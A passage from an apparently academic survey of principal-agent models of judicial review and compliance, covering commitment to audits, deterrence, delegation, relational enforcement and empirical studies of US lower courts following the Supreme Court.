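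Other justices have complained that lower courts disregard emergency orders. In April 2025 the Supreme Court stayed an order requiring the government to pay certain education grants, because the claims probably belonged in a different court. William Young, a district judge in Massachusetts, nevertheless ruled for researchers whose health grants the government had cancelled. The Court stayed most of his decision in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that lower court judges may disagree with the Court's decisions but are "never free to defy them". He said the Court had stepped in three times in a matter of weeks to enforce its own precedents.

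His charge of defiance is open to doubt in this case, because four of the nine justices would have left Young's decision in force. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the earlier order didn't settle the matter, since Young had also struck down the policy behind the cancellations.

Young apologised from the bench, saying that he "simply did not understand that orders on the emergency docket were precedent", according to Law & Crime. The next day another Massachusetts judge, Allison Burroughs, ruled for Harvard in a similar dispute and called Gorsuch's criticism "unhelpful and unnecessary", as Bloomberg Government's *Harvard Judge Blasts Justice Gorsuch’s ‘Unhelpful’ Criticism* (2025) reports. She wrote that judges were trying to find the right answer while the Court set precedent aside "without much explanation or consensus", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Federal Judges Are Fed Up With SCOTUS*.

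Her reply points to where the model fits these disputes worst. The agent in the model knows the principal's threshold exactly, so any departure from it is deliberate, whereas judges reading an unexplained order have to guess where the threshold is. The majority gave no reasons in at least seven of about 20 emergency orders on Trump administration policies, according to a New York Times article reposted as Reader Supported News' *Federal Judges, Warning of ‘Judicial Crisis,’ Fault Supreme Court’s Emergency Orders*. Some justices defend this by arguing that a full explanation could lock the Court into a view it might later abandon. Gabriel Sanchez, an appeals court judge, said in Bloomberg Government's *Judges Say Justices Need to Give More Emergency Docket Guidance* that lower courts can't tell whether such an order is a signal about future cases or concerns only the case at hand.

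The confusion continued into 2026. On September 10 the Court issued an unexplained stay, which in practice meant that Missouri would vote under its 2022 congressional map. Later that month a federal appeals court tried to put the state's 2025 map back into effect. Vladeck (2026), in *252. The Eighth Circuit’s Missouri Redistricting Mishegas*, calls that ruling indefensible but also blames the justices for intervening without explanation. The model's definitions of pandering and violation don't cover a judge who has misread what the higher court wants.

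A public rebuke like Gorsuch's corresponds to a higher penalty for reversal in the model. It may discourage real defiance, but it may also discourage judges from ruling against the government when the facts of a new case justify it. These two effects are hard to distinguish from the public record. If Young follows emergency orders more closely from now on, no one will be able to tell whether he is complying or pandering without examining the facts of the cases.

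## Committing in advance to review

In the models so far, the principal waits until the agent has ruled before deciding whether to review. Now suppose she can announce a review policy beforehand and bind herself to carry it out, even when she would rather not.

In the running example, where she sees only the ruling, she could promise to review a liberal ruling whenever her cost is below 0.5. By the earlier formula for the agent's cutpoint, the resulting 50 per cent chance of review is just enough to make him comply in every disputed case. In a case at 0.7, for example, a violation is worth 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.05 to him.

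His liberal rulings now come only from cases above 0.8, which are a fifth of the total. She reviews half of them, or one case in ten, at an average cost of 0.25 per review. Her expected loss is therefore 0.025 per case. Without commitment, it would be 0.150, or 0.056 if she knew the facts of every case.

A weaker promise would leave her worse off. If she reviewed only 40 per cent of liberal rulings, he would comply up to 0.53 and she would lose 0.059 per case. She would even spend more on reviews, 0.037, because he would issue more than twice as many liberal rulings.

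### The temptation to skip a review

As in the inspection game, full compliance leaves her nothing to correct, so skipping a promised review would save her 0.25 on average at no loss. An agent who expects her to skip it goes back to complying only up to 0.22.

Her promise is also hard to check because only she knows her review cost. When she declines to review a ruling, nobody else can tell whether the cost was above 0.5. She could instead review half of the liberal rulings, chosen by lot, whatever their review costs. That would be easier to verify but would double her loss to 0.05. With many cases a year, a published quota would work better, since she could fill it with the rulings that have the lowest review costs.

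A legislature can also commit the principal to review by requiring her to hear every appeal, as in Shavell's model of a court that can't refuse appeals. In the running example, she would lose 0.10 per case if a statute made her review every liberal ruling. That is four times her loss under the best promise, but less than her loss with no promise. Repeated dealings may make a promise believable without any law.

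### Rare checks and heavy penalties

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*, treats both the chance of conviction and the punishment as policies that society chooses. He looks for the combination that minimizes the sum of the harm from offences (net of offenders' gains), the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them.

Suppose offenders care only about the average punishment, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the severity. Halving the chance and doubling the severity leaves the number of offences unchanged but saves money on police and courts. The same argument applies at the new values, so the best policy is a chance of conviction close to zero and a very severe punishment. The case is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because the uncertainty also deters them.

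In the running example, once the principal can commit, full compliance requires a review rate of 0.8/(0.8 + *e*), where *e* is the penalty. Raising the penalty from 0.8 to 10 lowers that rate from 50 to about 7 per cent and the principal's loss from 0.025 to about 0.0005. Without commitment, no finite penalty was enough for full compliance.

Becker also gives reasons to stop short of the extreme. Studies at the time found that offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which in his theory means they like risk. For such offenders, the optimal chance of conviction is well above zero. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when punishment is very severe.

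### Audits in loan contracts

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, explains why so many loans are ordinary debt with a model built on a promise to audit. A borrower's income is uncertain, and only he observes it unless someone pays for an audit. Before the income is known, he and the lender agree on when an audit will take place and how much he will repay.

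Without an audit, he would always claim whichever income required the smallest payment, so he must owe a fixed sum whenever his income goes unaudited. He will request an audit only if its cost plus the payment after it is less than that sum. Townsend shows that, under certain conditions, only low incomes are audited under the best contract of this kind. Such a contract resembles debt, where the borrower repays a fixed amount in good times and defaults in bad ones, which leads to a costly examination. It also resembles an insurance policy with a deductible, where the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim.

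Under Townsend's contract, the lender audits every borrower who reports a low income. Townsend then shows that choosing which of them to audit at random can do better. Suppose a borrower earns either 20 or 100, and owes 10 if he earns 20 and 50 if he earns 100. If the lender catches him lying, he loses everything. A borrower with 100 keeps 50 if he is honest. If he claims to have earned 20, he keeps 90 unless he is audited. Auditing four in nine low claims is enough to keep him honest if he is indifferent to risk, since 5/9 × 90 = 50. If the borrower's dread of losing everything has no limit, Townsend finds that the lender can make audits as rare as he likes, much as in Becker's argument. Townsend concedes that the advantage of random audits weakens his explanation of debt.

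Rewarding honesty can make audits rarer still, because only an honest borrower can collect the reward. In the same example, suppose a borrower who claims a low income pays 16.67 if there is no audit, and nothing if an audit confirms his claim. If 40 per cent of low claims are audited, an honest poor borrower still pays 10 on average. A liar keeps 83.33 if he escapes an audit, so his average is again 0.6 × 83.33 = 50.

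Border and Sobel (1987) studied random audits with payments both before and after the audit. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, reports that Border and Sobel found examples in which the best contract combines large rewards with infrequent audits, and that the chance of an audit may fall as the agent's wealth rises. Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed that random audits can also be best when the borrower dislikes risk.

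All these contracts depend on the lender keeping her word. In the lottery example, every borrower who claims a low income is telling the truth, so a lender who has to pay for the audits would rather not conduct them.

### Audits without a promise

In the tax model of Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), the authority decides which returns to audit after receiving them. As in the inspection game, audits are worthwhile only if some taxpayers cheat.

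In the loan example, suppose an audit costs the lender 5, and she keeps the whole 100 if she catches a liar, who would otherwise have paid her 10. Auditing a liar then brings in an extra 90, so she is willing to audit only if at least one in 18 low claims is false. If borrowers are equally likely to earn 20 or 100, that means about 6 per cent of those with 100 must lie. She still audits four in nine low claims, but now because she might catch a liar.

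A principal who can't commit to auditing may even audit more than one who can. Khalil (1997) studied a government that buys from a monopolist and can commit to the terms of the purchase but not to an audit. According to the summary in *Costly state verification with ex post participation constraint* (Ahmadzadeh, 2023), audits are more likely in this case than under commitment.

The running example has a similar feature, though for different reasons. Without commitment, the principal reviews 22 per cent of liberal rulings instead of 50 per cent. But she sees 78 liberal rulings in every 100 cases instead of 20, so she conducts about 17 reviews instead of 10. She spends less on each review, because she reviews only when her cost is low.

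### Paying someone else to review

Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) proposed delegation as a substitute for commitment. A government that can't bind itself to audit tax returns can give the job to a separate agency and reward it enough to make auditing worthwhile. The agency will then audit even if the government would prefer to save the money.

In the running example, suppose the principal hires an auditor who bears the review cost and receives 0.5 for each completed review. He reviews whenever his cost is below 0.5, as she would have promised to do, so the agent complies fully. The fees come to 0.05 per case, of which the auditor spends 0.025 on reviews. If the principal can reduce his fixed salary by the remaining 0.025, the arrangement costs her no more than keeping the promise herself.

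The result depends on what she pays the auditor for. If he earned 1 for each reversal and nothing for confirming a ruling, he would have less reason to review as the agent's compliance improved. In equilibrium the auditor would review 44 per cent of liberal rulings and the agent would comply up to 0.64. That is well above the compliance limit of 0.443, because the auditor earns as much for correcting a trivial violation as for correcting a serious one. But no bounty of this kind, however large, would raise compliance to 0.8, since the auditor would then have nothing to earn.

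An auditor paid per review earns the same fee whatever he reports, which invites collusion. An agent caught in a violation at 0.7 would lose the outcome, worth 0.7, and suffer a penalty of 0.8, so he would pay up to 1.5 for a report that his ruling was correct. The principal could outbid him by adding a bonus of more than 1.5 for each violation reported, and under full compliance she would never have to pay it. But the bonus would give the auditor a reason to invent violations, or to demand money from honest agents for not inventing them. Someone would then have to check the auditor's reports, at a further cost.

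Delegation also works only if the principal can't quietly cancel the arrangement. Once the agent has ruled, the principal would gain by calling off the auditor's review. A public contract or an independent budget makes cancelling harder, so the auditor's independence matters as much as his pay.

### Committing to what happens without a review

Ahmadzadeh (2026) separates a regulator's commitment to emissions limits from her commitment to inspections, which most models combine. The regulator sets limits on firms' emissions and can inspect a firm to learn how cleanly it can operate. She can't pay or fine the firm, and the firm can shut down if the limit is too strict. She might be able to commit to the limits, to the inspections, to both or to neither.

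When the regulator can make both promises, she sets a common limit for the cleanest firms and doesn't inspect them. She inspects firms in the middle at random and rewards those that reported truthfully with a more lenient limit. The dirtiest firms close because they can't accept the limits they face.

If she can commit only to the limits, she can still make inspections credible by promising that a firm whose report calls for an inspection will face an impossibly strict limit if she doesn't inspect it. Skipping the inspection would drive the firm away and leave her with nothing, so she inspects. Ahmadzadeh finds that this works as well for the regulator as full commitment without random inspections. Committing only to inspections is never better and can be worse, because she may have to inspect some dirty firms that she would rather exclude.

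A similar default would work in the running example if the principal could set rulings aside without a review. Suppose a liberal ruling had no effect until she reviewed and approved it, and the agent suffered no penalty for a ruling she left unread. He could never gain from a violation, so he would comply fully. She would review whenever her cost was below 0.1, her average stake in the correct liberal rulings. Her loss would be about 0.019 per case, even less than with a promise to review. Ninety per cent of the correct liberal rulings would never take effect, and, as with summary reversal, her loss is small only because she has so little at stake above 0.8. She would also be tempted to let unread rulings stand, since all of them would be correct.

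*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a milder version, in which the agent may act freely up to a limit but must accept an audit to go beyond it. Companies give division managers budgets of this kind, and many countries' deficit rules have escape clauses for emergencies.

Suppose a manager always wants to spend 12 more than his division needs, and headquarters caps unaudited spending at 100. If the division needs 80, he spends 92. If it needs 95, he spends 100 and doesn't ask for an audit, because an audit would give him only 95. If it needs 110, he asks for an audit and receives 110, which is closer than the cap to the 122 he wants.

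Halac and Yared consider only rules without random audits. They prove that a cap with an escape clause is the best of these rules if audits are cheap enough. If audits are more expensive, headquarters may do better by auditing only managers with intermediate needs. But it must then let managers with the greatest needs overspend without an audit, and it must promise not to revise the budgets later. If headquarters can't keep that promise, the escape clause is the best rule whenever audits are worth having.

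Their result also explains why a principal would deliberately leave the agent some freedom. Even with full commitment, auditing everyone is never optimal, however cheap audits are. A low cap can keep managers who need little near the right amount without the expense of an audit.

### Deterrence and accuracy pull apart

Commitment is valuable because the policy that best deters noncompliance is usually not the one that most accurately judges afterwards who complied. Patty and Penn (2025) prove a general version of this in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*. In their model, a principal sees only a noisy signal of whether an agent complied, and commits in advance to reward every agent whose signal is above some threshold.

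Suppose the signal follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 for agents who comply and −1 for those who don't. A threshold of 0 rewards 84 per cent of agents who comply and 16 per cent of those who don't. This gap of 68 percentage points is the largest any threshold can produce, so a threshold of 0 gives agents the strongest reason to comply.

Now suppose 90 per cent of agents have complied, and the principal wants to make as few mistakes as possible. A doubtful signal probably comes from someone who complied, so she should lower the threshold for a reward. The most accurate threshold is about −1.1, at which she rewards 98 per cent of those who complied and 54 per cent of those who didn't. The gap shrinks to 44 points, so fewer agents would comply if they expected this leniency.

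In Patty and Penn's model, the two thresholds can coincide only if exactly half of the agents comply, which almost never happens. Information is costless for their principal, so the conflict doesn't depend on the cost of review. The conflict is extreme for a principal who promises costly reviews, because full compliance leaves her no mistakes to correct.

Heavier penalties and cheaper audits become more reliable remedies once a promise to review is binding. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) consider a benefits agency that commits to auditing certain shares of claims. They assume that claimants who could behave in more than one way choose the one that is worst for the agency. Even so, neither remedy ever makes the agency worse off.

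Their pessimistic assumption can leave the principal with no single best promise. In the earlier inspection game, with a penalty of 6, a promise to review exactly 40 per cent of decisions would leave the agent indifferent, and he might violate every time. A promise of 41 per cent would make him comply and would cost the principal 0.82 per decision instead of 2. A promise of 40.1 per cent would cost even less, and any rate above 40 per cent can be improved on by a slightly lower one. Das and colleagues find the same problem in their model, so they look for policies that are as close to the best as the agency wants.

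### Promises the agent cannot observe

A promise to review deters the agent only if he knows about it and believes it. A principal who would keep her word may gain nothing from being reliable if the agent can't tell her from one who wouldn't.

*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) shows this for contracts in general, with borrowing as the main example. A borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower then repays or defaults. If she defaults, a court gives the investor her assets. A borrower known to have assets worth 0.75 or more can credibly offer 50 per cent interest, which earns her 0.25. One known to have only 0.24 can credibly offer only 20 per cent and earns 0.16. If investors can't see a borrower's assets and think she might have only 0.24, even a rich borrower earns 0.16.

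The rich borrower can't show that she is rich by offering a higher rate, because a poor borrower would make the same offer and then default. Li reaches this result by restricting what the investor may believe after an unexpected offer, and the model covers a single transaction. It doesn't include inspections, but the lesson probably carries over to a principal who claims she will review more than she would like. To benefit from being reliable, she needs evidence that an unreliable principal couldn't produce.

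Li also cites a 1995 result by Bagwell, who found that a commitment can lose its value if the second player observes it with even slight noise. A lower court that is certain the higher court reviews half of its liberal rulings will attribute a year with few reviews to chance and continue to comply. The higher court could then cut its reviews without losing any compliance, so the lower court was wrong to be certain. Published review counts help only if the agent revises his beliefs when the numbers fall.

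### Credibility and the price of review

In the running example, compliance falls short only because the principal cannot credibly commit to review. If she could bind herself, she would choose full compliance, whether or not she knew the facts.

| Principal's average loss per case | Cannot commit | Can commit |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the ruling | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| Knows the facts | 0.056 | 0 |

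If the reviewer knows the facts and can commit in advance, she loses nothing, because she threatens to review only violations and the agent never commits one. If she sees only the ruling, she has to review some correct rulings for the threat to work. The remaining loss of 0.025 comes from carrying out reviews, and committing in advance cannot remove it.

That price rises with the review cost. In the next table, she sees only the ruling, and her review cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to *K*.

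| Highest review cost *K* | Loss without commitment | Loss with the best promise | Compliance under the best promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.025 | full |
| 5 | 0.273 | 0.125 | full |
| 10 | 0.295 | 0.250 | full |
| 12 | 0.299 | 0.281 | up to about 0.07 |

When *K* is 10, the best promise commits her to reviews that cost as much as 5, although no violation could cause her a loss of more than 0.8, so she would be strongly tempted to break it. When *K* is above about 11, full compliance is no longer worthwhile for her. At a *K* of 12, it would mean a loss of 0.30 per case, so she promises to review only about 8 or 9 per cent of liberal rulings and chooses to tolerate most violations. The best promise drops abruptly from full compliance to very little because intermediate promises require frequent reviews while the agent is still issuing many liberal rulings.

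## Repeated dealings between the same principal and agent

When a principal will face the same agent in many cases, breaking a promise to review can reduce his later compliance. If she skips a review he expected, he may stop believing she will carry out later ones and comply only as much as he would in a single case. The risk of this loss can partly substitute for a binding promise.

In the running example, suppose the principal promises to review every liberal ruling. The agent complies fully while she keeps the promise, but once she skips a review, he complies only up to 0.22 from then on. She loses 0.10 per case while she keeps the promise and would lose 0.15 per case after breaking it, so his belief that she will review is worth 0.05 per case to her. A single review can cost as much as 1, so she will carry out the most costly ones only if her future cases together count for at least 20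 times as much as the present one. If each case counts for a fraction δ of the one before, δ must be at least 20/21, or about 0.95.

Other promises that produce full compliance take less patience:

| Promise | Her loss per case if she keeps it | Most she can save by skipping one review | Lowest δ at which she keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every liberal ruling | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Review half of them, chosen by public lottery | 0.05 | 1 | 0.91 |
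| Review those that cost less than 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The last promise is the least burdensome and the least tempting to break, but it is the one the agent can't check. A principal who relies on her reputation may therefore have to choose a more burdensome policy that the agent can check.

Repetition can remove the limit by changing what the principal weighs against the cost of a review. Her stake in a single case may be close to zero, but in a long relationship she also weighs the agent's compliance in all later cases. Full compliance is still not guaranteed, because if the agent ignores her past conduct, she has no reason to keep her promises, and the two can repeat the one-round equilibrium forever.

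### Four votes to take a case

Lax found that discretionary review alone does not produce full compliance, and studied two things that increase compliance, the Supreme Court's rule of four and the justices' reputations.

Under the rule of four, four of the nine justices can take a case, although deciding it requires five. When the Court asked Congress in the 1920s for more freedom to refuse cases, Justice Willis Van Devanter gave an assurance that the justices always granted a petition if four favoured it, and sometimes if only three did (Hartnett 2026). Cameron and colleagues knew of no published formal model of the rule, so they left it out of their own model and treated the Court as a single actor.

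Lax argues that the Rule of Four increases the majority's power because it makes lower courts comply more. This would explain why the majority keeps a rule it could abolish, even though people usually see the rule as a protection for the minority.

The running example suggests how this could work (the numbers are not Lax's). Suppose the justices know the facts, the review cost is fixed at 0.1, and the median justice has the principal's threshold of 0.8. If she controlled the docket, she would take cases only up to 0.7. Suppose also that the four justices to her right would admit the evidence in every case, which puts their threshold at 1. In a case at 0.79, each of them would gain 0.21 from a reversal, so they vote to hear it. Once the Court hears the case, the median justice votes to reverse because the case lies below her threshold. The lower court foresees this and complies up to 0.8.

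If the review cost is again random, with *K* at 1, the rule raises the compliance limit from 0.443 to about 0.58. The median justice's average loss falls from 0.056 to about 0.027 per case, even though the other four sometimes force her into reviews she would rather skip. She would have liked to promise some of those reviews in advance, and the rule commits her to them.

This works only if four justices care enough about the violation. Simple Justice's *The Fourth Vote At SCOTUS* (2023) reports a warning from Jeffrey Fisher, who heads Stanford's Supreme Court Litigation Clinic, that lower courts might disregard precedents only the three liberal justices would defend. With the Court split six to three, those justices are one vote short of taking a case, so the precedents could lose their force without being overruled.

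Lax's second addition is a game in which lower courts are slightly unsure what the justices want. This gives the justices a reason to hide their true preferences to induce more compliance. For example, a justice who thinks a violation is too small to bother with might still vote to hear the case, so that lower courts think she is stricter than she is. Lax finds that even minimal uncertainty lets such tactics raise compliance further under the rule of four.

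Reputation in this sense is a belief about what kind of person someone is. The word can also mean a record of doing what others expect, which a person keeps up because others would respond badly to a lapse. The promises in the running example depend on such a record, and so does the next model.

### Inspections on a fixed schedule

In *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) study a regulator, the principal, and a firm, the agent. At any moment the agent is either in compliance or in breach, and only he knows which. His state changes only when a shock arrives, which happens at random. After a shock, he will probably be in compliance if he has been making an effort, and will certainly be in breach if he has made none. Because his state persists between shocks, an inspection today reveals something about his past effort. He reports his state to the principal, who can inspect at a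 cost and impose fines. He can quit at any time, which limits how heavily she can punish him. She can't commit to inspecting, but he can see whether she inspects.

The best equilibrium for her, among those with full effort and honest reports, works as follows:

1. While he reports compliance, he pays no fines and she inspects at fixed intervals.
2. If he reports a breach, he pays a lump sum, then a steady fine until he is back in compliance. She doesn't inspect him during this time. The lump sum rises as the next inspection approaches, so he gains nothing by hiding a breach in the hope of fixing it first.
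3. If an inspection exposed a false report, he would suffer the heaviest possible punishment.
4. If she missed a scheduled inspection, he would conclude that she had stopped watching, stop making an effort and quit.

The last two events never happen in equilibrium. The principal keeps inspecting even though she knows she will find nothing wrong, which no principal would do in a single round.

Full compliance here means full effort and honest reports, since shocks can cause a breach even when the agent makes full effort. Achim and Knoepfle assume that the principal would lose more from a breakdown than from all the inspections she needs. This assumption matters because it rules out a principal who cares too little about compliance to carry out those inspections.

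Suppose, for illustration, that effort costs the agent 1 a year, a shock arrives once a year on average, and full effort gives him a 90 per cent chance of being in compliance after each shock. Both sides discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and the heaviest punishment would cost him 30. By Achim and Knoepfle's formulas, a principal who inspects on a schedule must do so after every 2.4 years of reported compliance. If she could commit to random inspections, one every 14.5 years on average would be enough.

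Without commitment, the principal can't use that saving. Suppose she secretly drew lots to inspect in either March or June. If she drew March, she could wait until June without the agent ever knowing. She would be willing to inspect in March only if inspecting in June left her worse off afterwards by at least as much as she saved by waiting. But then she would do just as well by always inspecting in March, so she would gain nothing by keeping the date secret.

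Scheduled inspections also depend on compliance changing slowly. If shocks arrived ten times a year, a firm that had neglected its duties could easily recover before the next inspection. The principal would then have to inspect about every five months, whereas random inspections could be even rarer than before.

Achim and Knoepfle describe two ways to make random inspections credible. In German banking supervision, one authority schedules audits and the central bank carries them out, so the authority that orders an audit doesn't bear its cost. A regulator that oversees many firms can instead inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 inspected facilities for the year to April 2021.

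### Trust that wears off

*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) presents a second model, in which the principal cannot impose fines. In one example, a donor decides from day to day whether to keep paying aid to a government that may or may not be controlling corruption. The government's effort improves the quality of its administration, which again changes only when shocks arrive. The donor can observe quality only by inspecting. Her *trust* is the probability she assigns to high quality.

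Both sides act only on the current level of trust. The agent therefore doesn't punish the donor for a missed inspection, and she inspects only when she wants the information. In the equilibrium where the relationship lasts, it goes through a cycle:

1. After a passed inspection, trust is complete. She pays without inspecting, he makes no effort, and trust declines.
2. When trust has fallen far enough, she starts to inspect at random, and he makes some effort.
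3. If he passes, the cycle starts again. If he fails, she stops paying, and he makes full effort to win back her trust.
4. After a fixed time she inspects again. She resumes payments if he passes, and otherwise he has to start the recovery over.

Suppose the donor gains 1 a year from aid if quality is high and loses 3 if it is low. She is willing to pay only while trust is above 75 per cent. If shocks arrive every two years on average and the recipient makes no effort, trust falls from 100 to 75 per cent in about seven months. She begins random inspections before it falls that far.

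Achim and Knoepfle cite accounts of similar cycles in aid to Pakistan and Kenya, where corruption rose, donors froze their funds, and reforms brought the money back. But in another equilibrium, once the agent fails an inspection, he never makes an effort again and the donor never inspects again.

Repetition by itself therefore doesn't produce full compliance. If this donor could commit, the best policy would be either to inspect at a fixed rate forever, with the agent always making an effort, or to give up on the relationship. Cheaper inspections may not help her either, because she may be tempted to inspect so much that the relationship loses its value to the agent, who then has less reason to make an effort.

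### Dismissal and lighter duties

In *Trust with Evidence*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) lets the principal dismiss the agent. His example is a visa officer on a fixed wage who must study each application to learn whether the applicant qualifies. The officer dislikes the work and may also prefer one answer regardless of the facts. The employer can pay to verify a decision, reduce the officer's workload or fire him.

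Suppose first that the officer has no bias. His wage is 2 per period, studying an application costs him 1, and δ is 0.9. If he has to work in every period, his job is worth 10 to him, and an 11 per cent chance of a check is enough to make him work. Now suppose that passing one check would let him draw his wage forever without working. Passing would then be worth 20 to him, and a 5.6 per cent chance of a check would be enough.

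If the worker had to pass three checks before his workload was reduced, the chance of a check could be 9.7 per cent until the first, 8.3 per cent until the second and 5.6 per cent until the third. The employer would save on verification at every stage but pay for his idleness only at the end. Ahmadzadeh calls this "snowballing" and shows that some reduction in workload is always worth promising, however cheap verification is and however much shirking costs, though the worker must wait longer for it when verification is cheaper.

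An employer who can't commit to her future actions can't promise the officer permanent idleness, because she would fire him once he stopped working. She can promise only periods of lighter duties, after which he returns to work. If his bias is strong compared with his dislike of work, she also relies on dismissal. She then verifies only the decisions he is known to prefer, and if she happens not to verify a long run of these, he can lose his job even if every one was correct.

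Random verification works here without commitment because the principal and the agent both see the lottery that determines when the principal should verify. If she skips a check, the agent knows at once, and the relationship ends.

### How much compliance, and when to review

| Model | Compliance | Timing of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and scheduled inspections | Full effort and honest reports throughout | Fixed intervals, suspended during a reported breach |
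| Trust without fines | None after a passed inspection, partial later, full after a failed one | A break, then random when trust is high and at a fixed time when it is low |
| Dismissal and lighter duties | Full at first, later relaxed on purpose | Random, and less frequent after each passed check |

The timing of reviews is a poor guide to how much the agent complies. In the first model, the agent exerts full effort even though inspections come at known dates, which might look easy to evade. In the second, inspections are random and he exerts partial effort. A long break between inspections may mean that the agent has been honest since the last one, as in the first model, or that he is neglecting his duties, as in the second.

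The shortfall in compliance in the third model also differs from the one in the one-round argument, because the employer chooses to tolerate idleness as a reward for earlier work. Ahmadzadeh finds that the employer would do so even if she could commit.

### When repetition does not help

An impatient principal will skip reviews even if doing so damages her reputation. In Ahmadzadeh's model, she verifies only if the discounted value of the relationship covers the cost of the check. In the running example, when reviews are expensive (*K* = 10), the best promise requires reviews that cost as much as 5 but leaves her only 0.045 better off per case. Even if the agent could detect every skipped review, the principal would keep this promise only if δ were at least 0.99.

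Repetition also achieves less when the agent can't see whether reviews take place. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), an earlier version of the model with scheduled inspections, discusses a 2003 result by Ben-Porath and Kahneman for this case. The principal needs to catch some violations to show that she has been inspecting, so the agent must commit a few. Violations become negligible only as both sides become almost perfectly patient.

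Small penalties also make full effort harder to induce. In the numerical example with scheduled inspections, a maximum punishment below about 12.2 would not induce full effort even if everyone could always see whether the firm was in compliance. With a maximum of 12.5, the principal would have to inspect about every seven weeks, compared with every 2.4 years with a maximum of 30.

The Supreme Court is weak on at least two of these counts. Its penalties are small because lower court judges have life tenure. Lower courts can see which petitions the Court refuses, but the Court rarely explains why, so they can't easily tell whether the justices have stopped enforcing a precedent or merely had more important cases to hear.

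## Evidence on whether the threat of review changes behaviour

The models predict that agents comply more when review is more likely, that principals review the rulings they have most reason to suspect, and that violations occur mainly where the agent has a lot at stake and the principal has little. Each prediction could hold without the others. For example, lower courts might follow the Supreme Court out of habit even if the justices chose their cases exactly as the models predict.

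### Does likelier review bring more compliance?

Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, examined 450 search-and-seizure rulings by the US courts of appeals, fifteen from each year between 1961 and 1990. They used the facts of each case, such as where the search took place and whether the police had a warrant, to predict how the Supreme Court would have decided it, and allowed for the Court's growing conservatism. The courts of appeals ruled as predicted in 354 cases, or 78.7 per cent.

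Judges who fear reversal should be most careful when review is most likely. To test this, Klein and Hume estimated how likely review would be in each case if the lower court committed a violation, using only what the judges could know before they ruled. Review was more likely if the trial judge had published an opinion (a sign of an important case), if the whole appeals court heard the case instead of the usual three judges, or if the courts of appeals disagreed about a legal issue in the case. It was less likely in years when the courts of appeals decided more cases.

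| Estimated chance of review after a violation | Rulings | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 52 | 96% |
| 10% to 30% | 301 | 79% |
| 30% to 50% | 21 | 71% |
| 50% to 80% | 67 | 69% |
| Above 80% | 9 | 56% |

Klein and Hume find that lower courts comply less as review becomes more likely, the opposite of what would happen if fear of reversal drove compliance. After they control for the judges' ideology and how predictable the Supreme Court's view was, raising the chance of review from 10 to 50 per cent lowers the chance of compliance by only about 6 percentage points, and this estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. They conclude that fear of reversal can't explain why lower courts comply so often, though they accept that it may affect some rulings.

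Rising caseloads also seem to have had little effect on compliance. The courts of appeals decided 2,681 cases in 1961 and 19,322 in 1990, so a violation was much more likely to escape notice by 1990. Yet Klein and Hume estimate that judges were only about 2 per cent less likely to comply in 1990, with a wide margin of error. Only one result supports fear of reversal, and the effect is small. Courts that the Supreme Court had recently reversed unusually often were more compliant, by about 4 percentage points between a court near the top of the range and one near the bottom.

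Trial judges may behave differently, since higher courts review their decisions more often. *Strategic Anticipation and the Hierarchy of Justice in U.S. District Courts* (2008) used a statistical model that treats rulings as strategic choices, and found that the expected response of the appeals courts constrains district judges. The study covered only cases that the appeals courts later reviewed.

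### Why the comparison can mislead

The chance of review depends on how much compliance the principal expects. Cameron and colleagues complained in 2000 that studies of review mostly ignored compliance and studies of compliance ignored review, although each affects the other. Klein and Hume deal with part of this problem by treating every ruling as a violation when they estimate its chance of review, so the actual ruling doesn't influence the estimate. But the features that attract review may also change how much the agent wants to defy the principal.

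The next table uses the running example to show how much this matters. In every row, the agent complies only because he fears review, and the principal sees only the ruling.

| Change to the running example | Chance of review after a liberal ruling | Agent's cutpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.22 |
| Agent's stakes double | 25% | 0.14 |
| Both sides' stakes double | 39% | 0.26 |

In the first two rows, compliance is lower when review is more likely. When both courts care twice as much, the chance of review nearly doubles but compliance hardly rises. Important cases probably raise the stakes for both courts, so Klein and Hume's test could miss a real effect of the threat. They considered a version of this objection and doubted it, because a judge who defies the Supreme Court in an important case also risks a precedent that binds the whole country.

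The objection is weaker for rising caseloads, which make review scarcer without obviously changing what a lower court wants. In the model, scarcer review should reduce compliance. But if reviews were already very rare in 1961, the threat would have produced so little compliance that it could not fall much further. With *K* at 10, the agent in the running example complies only up to 0.03, and a sevenfold increase in *K* lowers that limit almost to zero. Very rare reviews in 1961 would reconcile the model with the flat trend but leave the high level of compliance unexplained.

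Klein and Hume's sample may also have distorted their results. They put the average chance of review after a violation at 27 per cent, which seems far too high for the courts of appeals as a whole. In the random sample that Cameron and colleagues drew, the Supreme Court reviewed 18 of more than 1,100 rulings. If a fifth of those rulings were violations, it reviewed at most about 8 per cent of the violations. Cameron and colleagues then added every other search ruling by the courts of appeals that the Supreme Court had reviewed, and corrected for this by giving the reviewed cases less weight. Klein and Hume used data from the same researchers, and their estimates suggest that the data included the added cases. They report a correction for uneven sampling across years but none for the extra reviewed cases.

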